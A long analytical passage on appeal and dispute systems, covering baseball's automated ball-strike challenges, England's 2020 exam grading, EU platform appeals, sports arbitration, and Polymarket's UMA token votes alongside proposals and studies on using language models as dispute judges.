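Adding *pc* to both sides gives *p*(*g* + *c*) > *c*, and therefore:

*p* > *c* / (*g* + *c*)

Baseball analysts measure both *g* and *c* in runs. They know from past seasons how many runs a team scores on average from each combination of outs, runners, balls and strikes, so *g* is the difference between the average after a ball and the average after a strike. *c* is harder to estimate because it depends on the bad calls still to come. Baseball Savant's *ABS Metrics Documentation* uses 0.2 runs throughout. If reversing a call would gain 0.3 runs, the player needs to be 0.2/(0.3 + 0.2) = 40% sure that the call was wrong.

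In *Challenge or Pass?*, Pipping-Gamón, Sissman and colleagues (2026) instead estimate *c* separately for each stage of the game. They compare two first-inning calls, both with two outs and both challenges still available. Starling Marte of the Kansas City Royals had two runners on base when the umpire called a third strike on a pitch outside the zone. The strike ended the inning, whereas a ball would have loaded the bases. Nathaniel Lowe of the Cincinnati Reds had nobody on base when the umpire called the first pitch to him a strike.

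| | Gain (*g*) | Value of lost challenge (*c*) | Confidence needed | With *c* fixed at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marte | 0.782 runs | 0.090 runs | 10.3% | 20.4% |
| Lowe | 0.032 runs | 0.085 runs | 72.6% | 86.2% |

Lowe challenged and won, but winning does not show that he was right to take the risk. Marte let the call stand on a pitch that missed the zone by about 2.4 inches. In the researchers' model, a batter who perceived that pitch exactly where it was would be only 39% sure of winning, but this was still almost four times the confidence Marte needed to justify a challenge.

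The value of a challenge also depends on how many the team has left. If overturning a call at the start of a game would gain 0.10 runs, a home batter needs to be about 47% sure the call was wrong when his team has two challenges, and 61% sure when it has one. By the formula, those thresholds imply that the challenge is worth about 0.09 and 0.16 runs. Both values are below the league's figure of 0.2 on Baseball Savant, so a player who followed that figure would challenge too rarely if the thresholds are right.

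Players already behave roughly as the formula predicts. As the game nears its end, an unused challenge becomes almost worthless, so players should accept worse odds. With both challenges left, they succeeded 60.2% of the time in the first inning and 36.3% in the ninth, according to Baseball Reference. They should also accept worse odds when more is at stake. They won 58.9% of challenges on the first pitch to a batter and 38.3% on a full count, when the call means either a walk or a strikeout.

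The limit on failed challenges creates an opening for corruption. A catcher working for gamblers could waste both of his team's challenges early, which would leave the umpire's later mistakes uncorrected. Each wasted challenge would look like an ordinary misjudgment, so an investigator would have to compare many of the catcher's decisions with the break-even point and with other catchers' decisions in similar situations.

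### Why the overturn rate is not the error rate

Players challenge only the calls they think are wrong, so the 54% overturn rate is not the umpires' error rate across all calls. Pipping-Gamón and colleagues counted about 355,000 called balls and strikes over the season. Players challenged 3% of these, and the system reversed 1.6% of the total.

The true error rate is higher than 1.6% because players missed many bad calls. FanGraphs looked at the most valuable calls in the season's first few days, those worth at least a third of a run. Of 831 such calls, 64 were wrong, or 7.7%. Players had 21 of them reversed, leaving 43 wrong, or 5.2%. The sample is small, but challenges also recovered only about a third of the value of wrong calls in 983 games after the mid-season break, or 0.452 of 1.347 runs a game. Catchers recovered on average 40% of the value available to them, according to Baseball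 Savant.

Two umpires can have the same overturn rate and very different error rates. Suppose each calls 150 pitches, and the first makes 12 errors while the second makes 3. If players challenge four calls by each umpire and win two, both umpires have an overturn rate of 50%. The rate also depends on how well players see the ball and how cautious they are about challenging. A 50% rate could mean that umpires are very good or that players have poor eyesight. *There's loads of ABS data from last season* (2026), an article on the league's website, argues for the first explanation because players win only half the time even though they choose which calls to challenge.

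Players can also have a high overturn rate without challenging well. Pipping-Gamón and colleagues used their formula to decide which calls to challenge in those 983 games. With this strategy, players would have made 6.14 challenges a game instead of 4.59 and won 43.8% of them instead of 54.7%. They would still have recovered 18.5% more runs, because they would have won slightly more challenges overall, and on more valuable calls. The comparison ignores how corrected calls would have changed the rest of each game, so it measures the value of those calls rather than a change in the final scores.

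Any operator who publishes an overturn rate for an AI judge should also publish an error rate from a random sample of all decisions. This is easy in baseball because cameras track every pitch, but for essays or removed posts, somebody has to judge the sample again.

### How judges respond to being overruled

*When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared 4.1 million called pitches from 2015 to 2026. In 2026, the zone umpires called moved closer to the automated one than the earlier trend predicted. After the system reversed a call, the umpire called later pitches near that edge of the zone differently, but the change did not consistently last into his next game. The league also redefined the strike zone in 2026, so the researchers could not tell how much of the season's shift came from the threat of being overruled.

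The threat of review can create a new bias. Lee and colleagues cite a study of tennis in which electronic reviews reduced officials' errors on close calls but made them more inclined to call the ball in, possibly because wrongly calling a ball out stops the rally and is therefore more embarrassing.

After a successful appeal, a language model will make the same mistake in the next similar case unless the operator changes the model or its instructions, and a rule that freezes the judge for the season may forbid such changes. Operators therefore need to group successful appeals by cause. Reversals for unrelated reasons may be ordinary error, but ten essays that lost marks for the same unusual but correct method suggest a fault that has probably also affected students who did not appeal.

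### England's 2020 exam grades

In 2020, a fault that affected many people at once overwhelmed England's exam appeals. After the government cancelled the summer exams because of Covid-19, Ofqual, the exam regulator, asked teachers to estimate each student's grade and rank the students in each subject. A statistical model then calculated how many of each grade a school should get, mainly from its results in the previous three years and its current students' earlier exam results. The highest-ranked students got the best of those grades.

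On 13 August, students received their results for A-levels, the exams that decide most university places. The model had set 39% of grades below the teachers' estimates. An outstanding student at a school with a history of poor results could come first in the class and still miss the top grade because the model had given the school no top grades. In very small classes the model used the teachers' estimates, which tended to be generous. Private schools had more of these classes, so their students were more likely to get the grades their teachers had estimated.

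The appeal rules did not address this complaint. Only schools could appeal, mainly on the grounds that somebody had used the wrong data or applied the model incorrectly. The outstanding student had no case, because the model had worked as designed. Students also could not challenge their teachers' rankings. Two days before the results, the government promised that schools could use marks from practice exams as evidence. Ofqual published rules for this on 15 August and withdrew them the same day. On 17 August it decided that students would receive their teacher's estimate unless the model's grade was higher.

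Letting every student appeal would not have solved the problem in time. The model had lowered about 280,000 A-level grades. At half an hour each, reviewing them would have taken 140,000 hours, or four weeks for 1,000 full-time reviewers, while universities were filling their places. Correcting everyone at once was faster, but it inflated grades. The share of A-levels graded A or above rose to about 38%, compared with about 28% under the model and 25% the year before. Much of that increase probably came from teachers giving borderline students the benefit of the doubt.

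### Re-marking exams today

Human examiners mark England's A-levels, and a school can ask the exam board to review a mark. The reviewer may change it only to correct an error, such as a missed page or a mark that no reasonable examiner could have given under the marking scheme, and not because they would have given a slightly different mark. If the school still disagrees, it can appeal to the board and then ask Ofqual to check whether the board followed its procedures.

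Restricting appeals to errors matters because a second opinion can benefit the person appealing even when the first was fair. Suppose an essay deserves 48 marks, the pass mark is 50, and each marking adds a random error with a standard deviation of 3 marks. The student has a 25% chance of passing the first time. If students who fail can have their essays marked afresh, that chance rises to 44% (1 − 0.75²), although the essay is no better. Students with equally good essays who do not appeal, perhaps because their school will not pay, still have a 25% chance.

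Warning students that an appeal could lower their mark does little to deter speculative appeals, because those who have already failed have little to lose. An AI judge makes the problem worse, since another run costs almost nothing and may give a different answer. Appeals should therefore go to a person, or to a different judge whose accuracy the operator has tested, rather than back to the same model. The reviewer should have to identify what was wrong with the first verdict.

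Because the exam board refunds the fee when the grade changes, the break-even formula applies here too. With a fee of £50, a student who values a better grade at £450 should appeal if the chance of success is above 10% (50/500). A fee that does not deter a wealthy school from appealing against every borderline grade may still stop a poorer one from pursuing a strong case.

Schools also have their own reasons to appeal. In Texas, test scores help decide school ratings, so a district gains most from appealing scores just below a threshold, even if a score further from the threshold contains a larger error. Letting students appeal for themselves would give them a remedy when the school has nothing to gain.

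### Appeals against online platforms

Under Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act, all but the smallest platforms must accept complaints free of charge for at least six months after they remove an item, restrict an account or refuse to act on a report. A shop can therefore complain that the platform removed its listing, and a rival that reported the listing can complain that the platform left it up. Platforms may use software to sort the complaints, but qualified staff must supervise the decisions.

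The platform is judging its own decision, which it may have had a financial reason to make. Article 21 therefore lets users take the dispute to an outside body certified by a national regulator. *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System* (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026) reports that there are eleven such bodies, all currently free for users. The platform pays whether it wins or loses. The bodies normally have 90 days to decide, which is faster than a court but too slow for a campaign video removed a week before an election.

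Appeals Centre Europe, one of these bodies, is based in Dublin and received 43,000 disputes between October 2025 and September 2026, according to its *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026). It had received about 22,000 in its first eleven months. It overturned the platform's decision in three-quarters of the cases where it could review the content. Glismann reported in May 2026, in *Plattformen schludern bei Hassrede und Accountsperren*, that the centre had found the platforms wrong in more than 1,700 cases and had criticised striking and recurring problems.

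As in baseball, the reversal rate is a poor measure of the platforms' overall accuracy, since people who go to an outside body have usually already failed to persuade the platform and still believe they are right. The rate also leaves out disputes in which the centre could not see the content. Platforms hold the posts they have removed, so they control the main evidence against themselves. If they were slower to hand over content in cases they expected to lose, the published rate would make them look more accurate than they were. A body can discourage this by ruling for the user when a platform withholds the content without a good reason.

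A user who wins an appeal to an outside dispute settlement body may still see no change. Article 21 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to engage with these bodies in good faith, but it does not make the rulings binding. Users could therefore judge their chances better from the share of rulings that platforms carry out than from the share of appeals that users win.

Sullivan and colleagues argue that the fees reward the bodies for handling many disputes instead of handling them well. A body paid per case has a reason to decide quickly, and perhaps to favour users, because they choose where to take their disputes. The law limits this incentive by forbidding the bodies to charge platforms more than their costs, though a body can still grow by taking more cases. Sullivan has led an association of technology companies, which have an interest in paying less. The high reversal rate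 could reflect favouritism or, more simply, many wrong platform decisions. Regulators could test this by giving several bodies the same disputes, with the platform's original decision removed, and comparing their rulings.

### The field-of-play doctrine

Sport gives more weight to finality. The Court of Arbitration for Sport, which hears many international sports disputes, will not normally review a referee's decision about play. Anisi lists the exceptions to this rule, known as the field-of-play doctrine, as "bad faith, arbitrariness, or a legal error". The court defers to referees because its arbitrators did not see the incident as it happened and are not specialists in the sport, and because routine reviews would weaken referees' authority and leave results uncertain.

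The doctrine can leave even an admitted mistake in place. At the 2004 Olympics, judges gave the South Korean gymnast Yang Tae-young a starting value of 9.9 on the parallel bars when his routine was worth 10. He finished third in the all-around, 0.049 points behind the American winner, Paul Hamm. The sport's federation suspended three judges, but the court refused to change the result because Yang's team had not protested in time. The gymnasts also had one apparatus left after the mistake, and nobody could know how they would have performed with Yang in the lead.

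This last reason applies equally when a machine makes the mistake, because the players still respond to the call. The argument that arbitrators were not at the match is weaker for machine calls. A referee's view of an incident cannot be recovered, but an operator can keep the camera images, sensor readings and settings, and an expert can use them to recalculate the call months later. With the right records, a court may be better able to check a measurement than the officials were during the match.

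The exceptions for bad faith and arbitrariness are harder to apply to an algorithm. Anisi argues that both make sense only for someone with a will, which an algorithm lacks. If the court treats the machine's output as the referee's decision, a team may have no way to challenge it and nobody to hold responsible.

People configure and run AI referees, and they can act in bad faith, for example by switching off the ball tracking to help a friend win a bet. The difficult cases are accidental faults, such as a camera that has moved slightly. Under the existing doctrine, the result would probably stand, as it does after a human referee's honest mistake. That seems reasonable for one bad call, but less so for a fault that has affected one team throughout a tournament.

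Sports bodies could avoid the argument about a machine's state of mind by writing a more practical exception into their rules. A call would stand if the approved system was running with the approved settings and within its tested margin of error. Otherwise, a panel could review it. Teams would need access to the logs to use the exception, and a short deadline would keep them from searching for technical faults weeks after a defeat.

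A language-model judge's verdict on the same case can vary from run to run. A party who loses on a run that goes against the judge's usual verdict has lost partly by chance. That is arbitrary in the everyday sense, but whether it would be legally arbitrary is an open question. The parties can avoid that question by agreeing in advance to use the majority verdict from several runs.

### Finality against correction

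How long an appeal should stay open depends on what other people do based on the verdict. Baseball umpires have to settle a call before the next pitch. An exam board can correct a grade weeks later without taking anything from another student, unless a university has already given the first student's place to someone else. If an AI judge decides who wins a prize or a bet, the organiser can hold back payment until the appeal deadline passes, because money is hard to recover from the wrong winner. Proven corruption can justify reopening a result long after an ordinary appeal would be too late.

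The standard of review also affects finality. Football's video officials are supposed to intervene only for a "clear and obvious error", as Anisi explains, so most close judgments stay with the referee. Baseball's system overturns the umpire's call even if the ball missed the zone by a tiny margin. This works when the reviewer can measure more accurately than the original judge. But if the margin is smaller than the instrument's error, a reversal is little better than a guess, and letting the first call stand would be as accurate. On questions of judgment, a reviewer this strict may replace one reasonable opinion with another.

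Free appeals help people with small but valid complaints. If an appeal costs £50, refunded only if it succeeds, someone who values a removed post at £20 would need to be more than 71% sure of winning (50/70) for the appeal to be worthwhile. Many wronged users would give up, and the platform could treat their silence as a sign that its decisions were accurate.

When an appeal is free, however, the required chance of success in the formula is zero, so an interested party can file hopeless appeals to delay a verdict or overload the reviewers. Suppose reviewers can handle 1,000 appeals a week and normally receive 800. If a rival's campaign adds 5,000 in one week, the backlog at the end of that week is 4,800. The reviewers can then reduce it by only 200 a week, so clearing it takes another 24 weeks. The campaign would also cost money for platforms that pay for each case.

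Baseball limits failed appeals but not successful ones, which discourages guessing without penalising teams whose appeals succeed. The limit works because a team keeps the same identity throughout a game, whereas a platform user can evade a limit on each account by opening new ones. Some prediction markets instead require a deposit that the challenger loses if the dispute fails. This works even for anonymous users but favours those with more money.

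The Digital Services Act keeps appeals free but penalizes people who abuse them. If someone frequently files manifestly unfounded complaints, the platform must warn them and then suspend handling of their complaints for a reasonable period. An outside body can make a user repay the platform's fees if the user has clearly acted in bad faith. These rules protect honest users better than a fee would, but they let the platform decide which complaints against it are unfounded. A regulator should therefore check a sample of the complaints that platforms refuse to hear.

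## Prediction markets where judges can also bet

A prediction market can't pay the winners until an oracle (a person, vote or system) reports the outcome. On Polymarket's international platform, holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA decide disputed results by vote, with one vote per token. *The mysterious crypto judges who settle Polymarket disputes* (Osipovich and Kessler, 2026), a Wall Street Journal article, reported that nothing prevents these voters from ruling on their own bets. An AI judge has no bets of its own, but bettors may still be able to influence what it reads, and someone has to be able to correct its mistakes.

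### From proposal to token vote

On Polymarket, a "Yes" share pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 12 cents implies a chance of about 12%. Polymarket's documentation describes how a market settles:

1. Someone proposes an answer and posts a bond, typically $750.
2. For two hours, anyone can challenge the answer by posting an equal bond. If nobody does, the market pays out and the proposer gets the bond back plus a reward. A proposer who was wrong or too early loses the bond.
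3. A challenge leads to a second proposal, which people can challenge in the same way.
4. A second challenge sends the question to UMA's token holders, who debate it on the chat service Discord for 24 to 48 hours and then vote for about 48 hours.

Trading continues throughout. Polymarket says that only 0.21% of its markets went to a vote over 12 months (Devor, 2026, *Polymarket's Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes*, in Barron's). But there were 354 votes in March 2026, more than three times as many as a year earlier.

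The bond deters people with small bets much more than people with large ones. Under the break-even formula for appeals, a trader who would gain $100 from reversing a proposal should risk the $750 bond only if the chance of winning is above 88% (750/850). For a trader who would gain $100,000, a 1% chance is enough. Careless proposers do lose their bonds. PolymarketGuide's *Securing the Oracle* describes two who lost a combined $32,250, equal to 43 standard bonds.

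Voters must also lock up tokens to vote, and those on the losing side forfeit some of them to the winning side. Polymarket told Devor that this creates "strong financial disincentives to vote against a verifiable outcome". But the penalty falls on whoever disagrees with the majority, even if the majority is wrong. It deters a lone dishonest voter who expects to lose, while a dishonest bloc large enough to win would collect tokens from the honest voters it defeated.

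A large holder has another reason to be honest, because a corrupt vote could destroy the token's value. In May 2026 all UMA tokens were worth about $46 million, so half of them would have cost at least $23 million. But an attacker needs only enough tokens to outvote the people who take part, which could cost much less.

### How many voters had bets

*Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026) reports that The Wall Street Journal linked at least 60% of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts. In about one in five disputes, at least one voter had a financial stake in the result. Gensyn, which sells AI infrastructure and runs a rival prediction market, says the same investigation found more than 300 such disputes in a year. The true numbers could be higher, because a voter can bet from a second account that nobody has linked to the first.

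Barron's found conflicts more often. In a random sample of 50 markets that UMA voters had settled, 36 (72%) included voters with live bets on the result, and all of those voters chose the side they had bet on. The sample's margin of error is roughly 12 percentage points, too small to explain the difference between 72% and one in five. The two publications may have linked accounts differently or counted different kinds of dispute.

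A vote that matches the voter's bet does not prove corruption, since someone who honestly thinks the answer is Yes will bet on Yes and vote for it. A better test would look at voters who bet before the disputed event, when they were betting on what would happen rather than on how to interpret an ambiguous rule afterwards. If they still nearly always interpreted the rule in favour of their own bets, honest belief would be a poor explanation.

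UMA's founder, Hart Lambur, told Barron's that the conflicted votes "didn't shift the overall vote outcome at all". That may be true if one subtracts those votes from the total, but a large holder can also influence other voters, because those who end up in the minority lose tokens.

A voter with a large share of the vote can also move prices without deciding the result. In one $12 million market, traders bet on whether Donald Trump would talk to the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in March 2026. Trump said he had, but Chinese state media did not confirm a conversation that month. On 29 March, a voter with about 10% of the vote announced a Yes vote on Discord, and the odds of Yes rose as high as 96.5%. Polymarket then said that there was no consensus of credible reporting, dozens of voters switched sides, and the market settled as No. Anyone who bought Yes shares before the announcement and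 sold them near the peak would have made money despite the final result. There is no public evidence that the voter did this.

A prominent voter known as Scout admitted that he regularly voted on markets he had bet on. UMA.rocks, a service that let token holders delegate their votes, removed him over allegations of market manipulation. Scout told the Journal that the alternative was "morons with no conflict of interest". Traders often know a market's rules best, but they could share that knowledge by submitting evidence and arguments, as the parties to a court case do, and leave the vote to others.

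### Who found the nine wallets

Nine wallets cast roughly half of the UMA votes in Polymarket disputes over three years, according to Outlook Money's *How nine crypto wallets influence billion dollar Polymarket disputes*. The finding comes from a Bloomberg story by Nicole and Pogkas, *Nine anonymous crypto whales gain control over Polymarket dispute outcomes worth billions*. Gensyn describes it as nine wallets controlling nearly half of the voting power and wrongly credits it to the Journal, which found that the ten largest wallets held more than half of the votes in most disputes.

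Bloomberg's figure is a total over many votes, so the nine wallets did not necessarily have a majority in each one. They also may not represent nine people, since someone could own several of them, or one wallet could vote with tokens delegated by many people.

### The Strategy bitcoin sale

The company Strategy, formerly MicroStrategy, is known for buying bitcoin and rarely selling any. Polymarket users could bet on whether it would sell any by 11:59 p.m. Eastern time on 31 May 2026. On 1 June, Strategy disclosed in a regulatory filing that it had sold 32 bitcoin between 26 and 31 May for about $2.5 million, according to The Defiant's *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale* (2026). It was the company's first sale since 2022.

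Someone proposed No, and a trader challenged it. The second proposal was also No, and another challenge sent the question to UMA. The Yes side argued that the contract depended on when the sale took place, not when the company announced it. One trader had bet $19,610 and stood to collect about $200,000. But Polymarket posted a bulletin telling voters that nothing had confirmed a sale before the deadline and that later confirmation "does not qualify".

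Nobody seriously doubted that the sale had happened. Two contracts with the same question but later deadlines, 30 June and 31 December, had already paid out on Yes without a dispute. The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* reported that UMA's voters nevertheless chose No for the May contract. A trader who claimed to have lost $500,000 complained that Polymarket had kept the market open on 1 June and then changed the rules.

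The traders' reading was more natural, because a company that sells bitcoin on 28 May has sold it by 31 May, no matter when it files the paperwork. Requiring confirmation by the deadline lets the market settle without waiting for later filings, but that requirement should be in the contract before trading begins. Under Polymarket's rules, a clarification cannot change "the fundamental intent of the question", but Polymarket itself decided whether its bulletin did so.

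The vote is weak evidence that No was correct, because a voter who privately favoured Yes but expected the others to follow Polymarket's bulletin would have lost tokens by voting Yes. There is also no public evidence that voters' own bets decided the result. The bulletin probably influenced it more than those bets did, even though Polymarket has no formal vote.

Polymarket has also responded inconsistently to votes it considered wrong. In 2024 it rejected a ruling on whether Donald Trump's son Barron had helped create a cryptocurrency, DL News reported. Devor describes a case in which Polymarket refunded traders because it disagreed with UMA. But in 2025 it refused refunds after a large token holder helped settle a market as if Ukraine had agreed to a minerals deal with the United States, when it had not, according to Web3 Is Going Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates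 Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds*.

### Reforms to proposals and prices

The largest change to the process came before the Journal's investigation. Poettcker (2025), in *UMIP-189*, proposed a Polymarket-managed version of the oracle, which UMA approved that August and which lets Polymarket restrict who proposes answers. The first list of approved proposers had 37 addresses, belonging to employees of Polymarket and Risk Labs, the organisation behind UMA, and to users who had made more than 20 proposals with over 95% accuracy, according to The Block's *UMA’s oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties*.

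This reform targets careless proposals. *Reducing Proposal Disputes Through a Dual-Token Proposal Structure*, a post on UMA's forum, attributed most disputes to software errors and first-time proposers, and reported that the number of disputes had tripled while the dispute rate stayed flat or fell. UMA's *Managed proposers update* explains that anyone can still challenge a proposal and that the token vote remains final. The reform therefore does not address voters who have bet on the outcome.

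In August 2026 Polymarket began settling markets on seven cryptocurrencies by their average price over a period, according to Carter's *Polymarket ajuste la résolution des marchés de crypto-monnaies pour contrer la manipulation* (2026). If the period were five minutes, pushing the price up by 2% for the last ten seconds would raise the average by less than 0.07%. Averaging protects the price data used to settle these markets, but it does not help with questions about wars or company announcements.

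Polymarket's founder, Shayne Coplan, has called the dispute process "messy" and suggested that improvements are coming. Polymarket's separate US platform does not use UMA. On the international platform, no rule against voting on one's own bets has come to light. In June, traders disputed a $345 million market on peace between the United States and Iran because the contract required a "permanent" end to hostilities (Dina, 2026, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*). Bettors later threatened to sue over the ruling (Ynetnews, *Bettors threaten lawsuit over Polymarket's Iran deal ruling*). A lawsuit reported in July alleges that the settlement process is open to manipulation (Vigna, 2026, *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines*).

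A ban on betting by voters would be hard to enforce while they can bet from anonymous accounts. Pausing trading during a dispute would be easier, and would stop voters from profiting by announcing their votes. But it would also prevent honest traders from selling their shares for several days.

### Agreement between AI judges and UMA

In *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) tested whether AI could replace the vote. They gave five language models the rules of 259 disputed markets and told them to search the web only for information available before each final decision. They ran each model three times per market and took its majority answer.

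| Model | Agreed with the final result | Same answer in all three runs |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 89.58% | 87.64% |
| Qwen Max | 89.19% | 96.14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.03% | 95.75% |
| GPT-4o | 78.38% | 64.09% |
| GPT-4o search preview | 71.43% | 86.10% |

DeepSeek matched 232 of the 259 results, one more than Qwen, so the test does not show which is better. Newer models might do better than all five.

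The study treats the final result as the correct answer, so a model that repeats a wrong result is scored as correct. Suppose 90% of the final results were right and every question had two possible answers. With the same 89.6% agreement rate, DeepSeek's accuracy would be 79.6% (89.6% − 10%) if it repeated every wrong result, and 99.6% (89.6% + 10%) if it disagreed with every wrong result.

Depending on the study's selection rules, the 259 markets may include the best-known example, a market on whether the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July 2025. He wore a dark jacket, shirt and trousers to a NATO summit, traders argued over whether that was a suit, and voters chose No. A model that answered No would match the vote, but that would not settle what counts as a suit.

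Some of the 259 results may not have come from a token vote. The researchers included any market with at least one dispute and a final result. They describe a typical market as one in which somebody disputed the first proposal and nobody disputed the second. Under Polymarket's rules, such a market never reaches UMA's voters. These cases were probably easier to decide than those that went to a vote, so including them would raise the agreement rate.

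The study also gives no result for a judge that always answers No. If 80% of the markets had resolved No, it would have scored 80% without reading anything. A model that searches the web during a dispute may find the market's odds or comments from voters with a lot of voting power, which could help it predict the vote without working out the answer.

A more informative test would have people with no bets judge the 27 markets on which DeepSeek disagreed with the final result, along with a random sample of the others. They should see the contract and the evidence, but not DeepSeek's verdict or the final result. Their answers would show which of the two tended to be right when they differed.

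Wen and colleagues also tested whether models could predict disputes from the wording of a contract. The best model was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An operator therefore cannot rely on these models to find ambiguous contracts before people bet on them.

### Credible neutrality

Gensyn's case for AI judges depends on credible neutrality. An oracle is credibly neutral if, given the true answer and the state of the world, the probability of each answer it might give is the same regardless of who has bet what. Proposed answers on Polymarket do not meet this standard, because the people who propose them can see the bets first and may hold some themselves. A coin toss and a potato (Gensyn's example) are both neutral, so an oracle also has to be accurate.

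Gensyn argues that a language model can come close to both if the operator fixes the model and its prompt before the market opens. But the definition has a gap, because the state of the world includes the evidence. An AI judge that faithfully read a tampered thermometer, as the Paris one may have been, would still count as neutral, since the bets would have changed the evidence without changing how the judge responded to it. Gensyn treats robust data sources as a separate requirement, which it has not yet fully worked out.

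Two other proposals show how hard that requirement is to meet. *Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Gensyn, Harvard and the University of Tokyo, proposes paying traders to submit evidence that can also settle the market. An AI judge would check the evidence, and people could stake money to dispute its decisions. The design limits how much traders can gain by withholding evidence, but relies on the judge and the disputes to catch fabrications. *The Market Is the Reward* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) recommends that operators test AI judges on fabricated and conflicting sources, and separate trading from judging. In its simulation, paying a monitor for each report rather than for new evidence produced many repeated reports, and the average number of wrongly settled contracts rose from 0.80 to 2.22 per market of up to 60 contracts.

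### The threshold result

Gensyn proposes that an AI judge answer first and that token holders can overturn its answer only with a large majority. Let *e* be the chance that the AI's answer is wrong and *a* the share of votes needed to overturn it. Suppose an attacker controls some of the votes and wants a wrong result, while everyone else votes honestly.

If the AI is right, which has probability 1 − *e*, the attacker needs a share *a* of the votes to overturn its answer. If the AI is wrong, which has probability *e*, the attacker needs only a share above 1 − *a* to stop the honest voters from reaching *a*.

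Gensyn measures how easy each attack is by subtracting the share it needs from 1. That gives 1 − *a* for the first attack and *a* for the second. It then multiplies each by the chance that the opportunity arises, and calls the larger product the system's vulnerability:

vulnerability = max{(1 − *e*)(1 − *a*), *ea*}

If bettors can shape the first answer, they can make *e* anything from 0 to 1. The vulnerability is 1 − *a* at *e* = 0 and *a* at *e* = 1. The designer has to plan for the larger of these, which is at least 1/2 because the two add up to 1. The best choice is therefore *a* = 1/2, a simple majority.

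If bettors cannot shape the answer, *e* is fixed. Raising *a* makes the first product smaller and the second larger, so the maximum is lowest where they are equal:

(1 − *e*)(1 − *a*) = *ea*

1 − *e* − *a* + *ea* = *ea*

*a* = 1 − *e*

Substituting this value of *a* into either product gives a vulnerability of *e*(1 − *e*). With an error rate of 5%, the best threshold is 95% and the vulnerability is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. With the same AI, a simple majority would give a vulnerability of 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475, ten times as high.

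### What a 95% threshold allows

The algebra is correct, regardless of Gensyn's commercial interest in AI judges. But the vulnerability score does not measure the chance of a wrong verdict. It rates an attack that needs 6% of the votes as only slightly easier than one that needs 10%, although a single Polymarket voter may have 10% and could carry out either.

At a 95% threshold, anyone with just over 5% of the votes can stop a wrong answer from being corrected. If an attacker has 6%, the honest voters have only 94%, so the AI's mistake stands. The table gives the largest share of verdicts that an attacker could make or keep wrong when the AI's error rate is 5% and all other voters are honest and accurate.

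| Attacker's share of votes | Simple majority | 95% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 0% | 5% |
| 40% | 0% | 5% |
| 60% | 100% | 5% |
| 96% | 100% | 100% |

The high threshold is much safer against a bloc with more than half of the votes, but worse against one with between 5% and 50%. The voter in the Trump–Xi market had about 10%, and the voter in the Ukraine minerals market had more than 25%, by Gensyn's account. Under the high threshold, either could have blocked a correction alone. The nine largest wallets might have a majority if they voted together, in which case the high threshold would help. Which rule is safer depends on how often large holders act together, and nobody has published good evidence on that.

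Honest disagreement can also block a correction. If 6% of voters misread the contract, the other 94% cannot overturn the AI's wrong answer. On the ambiguous questions that cause many disputes, 95% agreement on the right answer may be rare.

Gensyn's extension to questions with several possible answers makes blocking even easier. Suppose there are five wrong answers, the AI gives each 1% of the time, and the attacker must choose one in advance. The recommended threshold is then 0.95/(0.95 + 0.01), or about 99%. A bettor whose wrong answer happened to match the AI's would need only slightly more than 1% of the votes to protect it.

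The average error rate can also mislead. A bettor who studies the model may find a type of question that it gets wrong 60% of the time. With the threshold still at 95%, the vulnerability on those questions is 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57, worse than the 1/2 that a simple majority guarantees. Gensyn suggests setting the threshold for each question by the model's stated confidence, so that an answer given with 60% confidence would need a 60% vote to overturn. This works only if answers given with 60% confidence are right 60% of the time, and it fails on questions where the model is confidently wrong. Using several models may not help much if they share a weakness.

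### Escalation without a final token vote

Gensyn also suggests a series of appeals in which a cheap model answers first, anyone can pay for a more expensive model to reconsider, and token holders vote only as a last resort. This would save money on easy questions. The bond could double at each step to make frivolous appeals expensive, although traders with more money could still afford more appeals. The more expensive model should come from a different developer and search for evidence independently, or it may repeat the first model's mistake.

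The final decision still needs judges who have no bets on the outcome. To limit blocking, a 95% vote could overturn the AI immediately, and any case where between 50% and 95% of voters disagree with the AI could go to a small panel of people. A bloc with 6% of the votes could then delay a correction but not prevent it. Panel members would have to give their names, declare their holdings and accept a ban on trading in the markets they judge. Polymarket would have to pay them, but an independent body should choose them because Polymarket writes the contracts they would interpret.

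## Detecting corrupted decisions from betting and scoring data

A rule against judges betting on their own decisions does little unless somebody can detect a breach. Sports bodies look for signs of corruption in betting data because people who fix a result usually bet on it, and their bets can move the odds or create an unusual pattern of stakes. A judge's scores can also reveal corruption or bias if they favour the same party too often. Scoring data matters more for AI judges because few of them make decisions that people bet on.

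### How odds-based detection works

Betting odds imply a probability for each outcome. Decimal odds of 2.00, which return twice the stake, imply a 50% chance (1/2.00) before correction for the bookmaker's profit margin. A monitoring company makes its own forecast from public information, such as the strength of the teams, the score and the time left, and compares it with the odds during the match. Forrest and McHale (2019) explain in *Using statistics to detect match fixing in sport* that suspicion arises when the two diverge.

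Suppose two football teams would normally score 2.7 goals between them in 90 minutes, or 0.03 a minute. With ten minutes left, the expected number of further goals is 0.3. If goals arrive independently and at a steady rate, the chance of at least one more is 1 − e^(−0.3), or 26%. Bookmakers are offering 2.00 on another goal and 1.85 on none. These odds imply chances of 50% and 54%, which add up to 104% because they include the bookmakers' margin. Dividing 50 by 104 removes the margin and gives a 48% chance of another goal, almost twice the 26% calculated from the scoring rate.

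Analysts then look for an innocent explanation. A team may have sent everyone forward because it needs a goal to avoid relegation, or the model may not account for a goalkeeper's injury. Players sometimes save their energy when a match means little to them, which can look like deliberate losing. If they find no good explanation, the analysts judge how likely it is that someone fixed the match.

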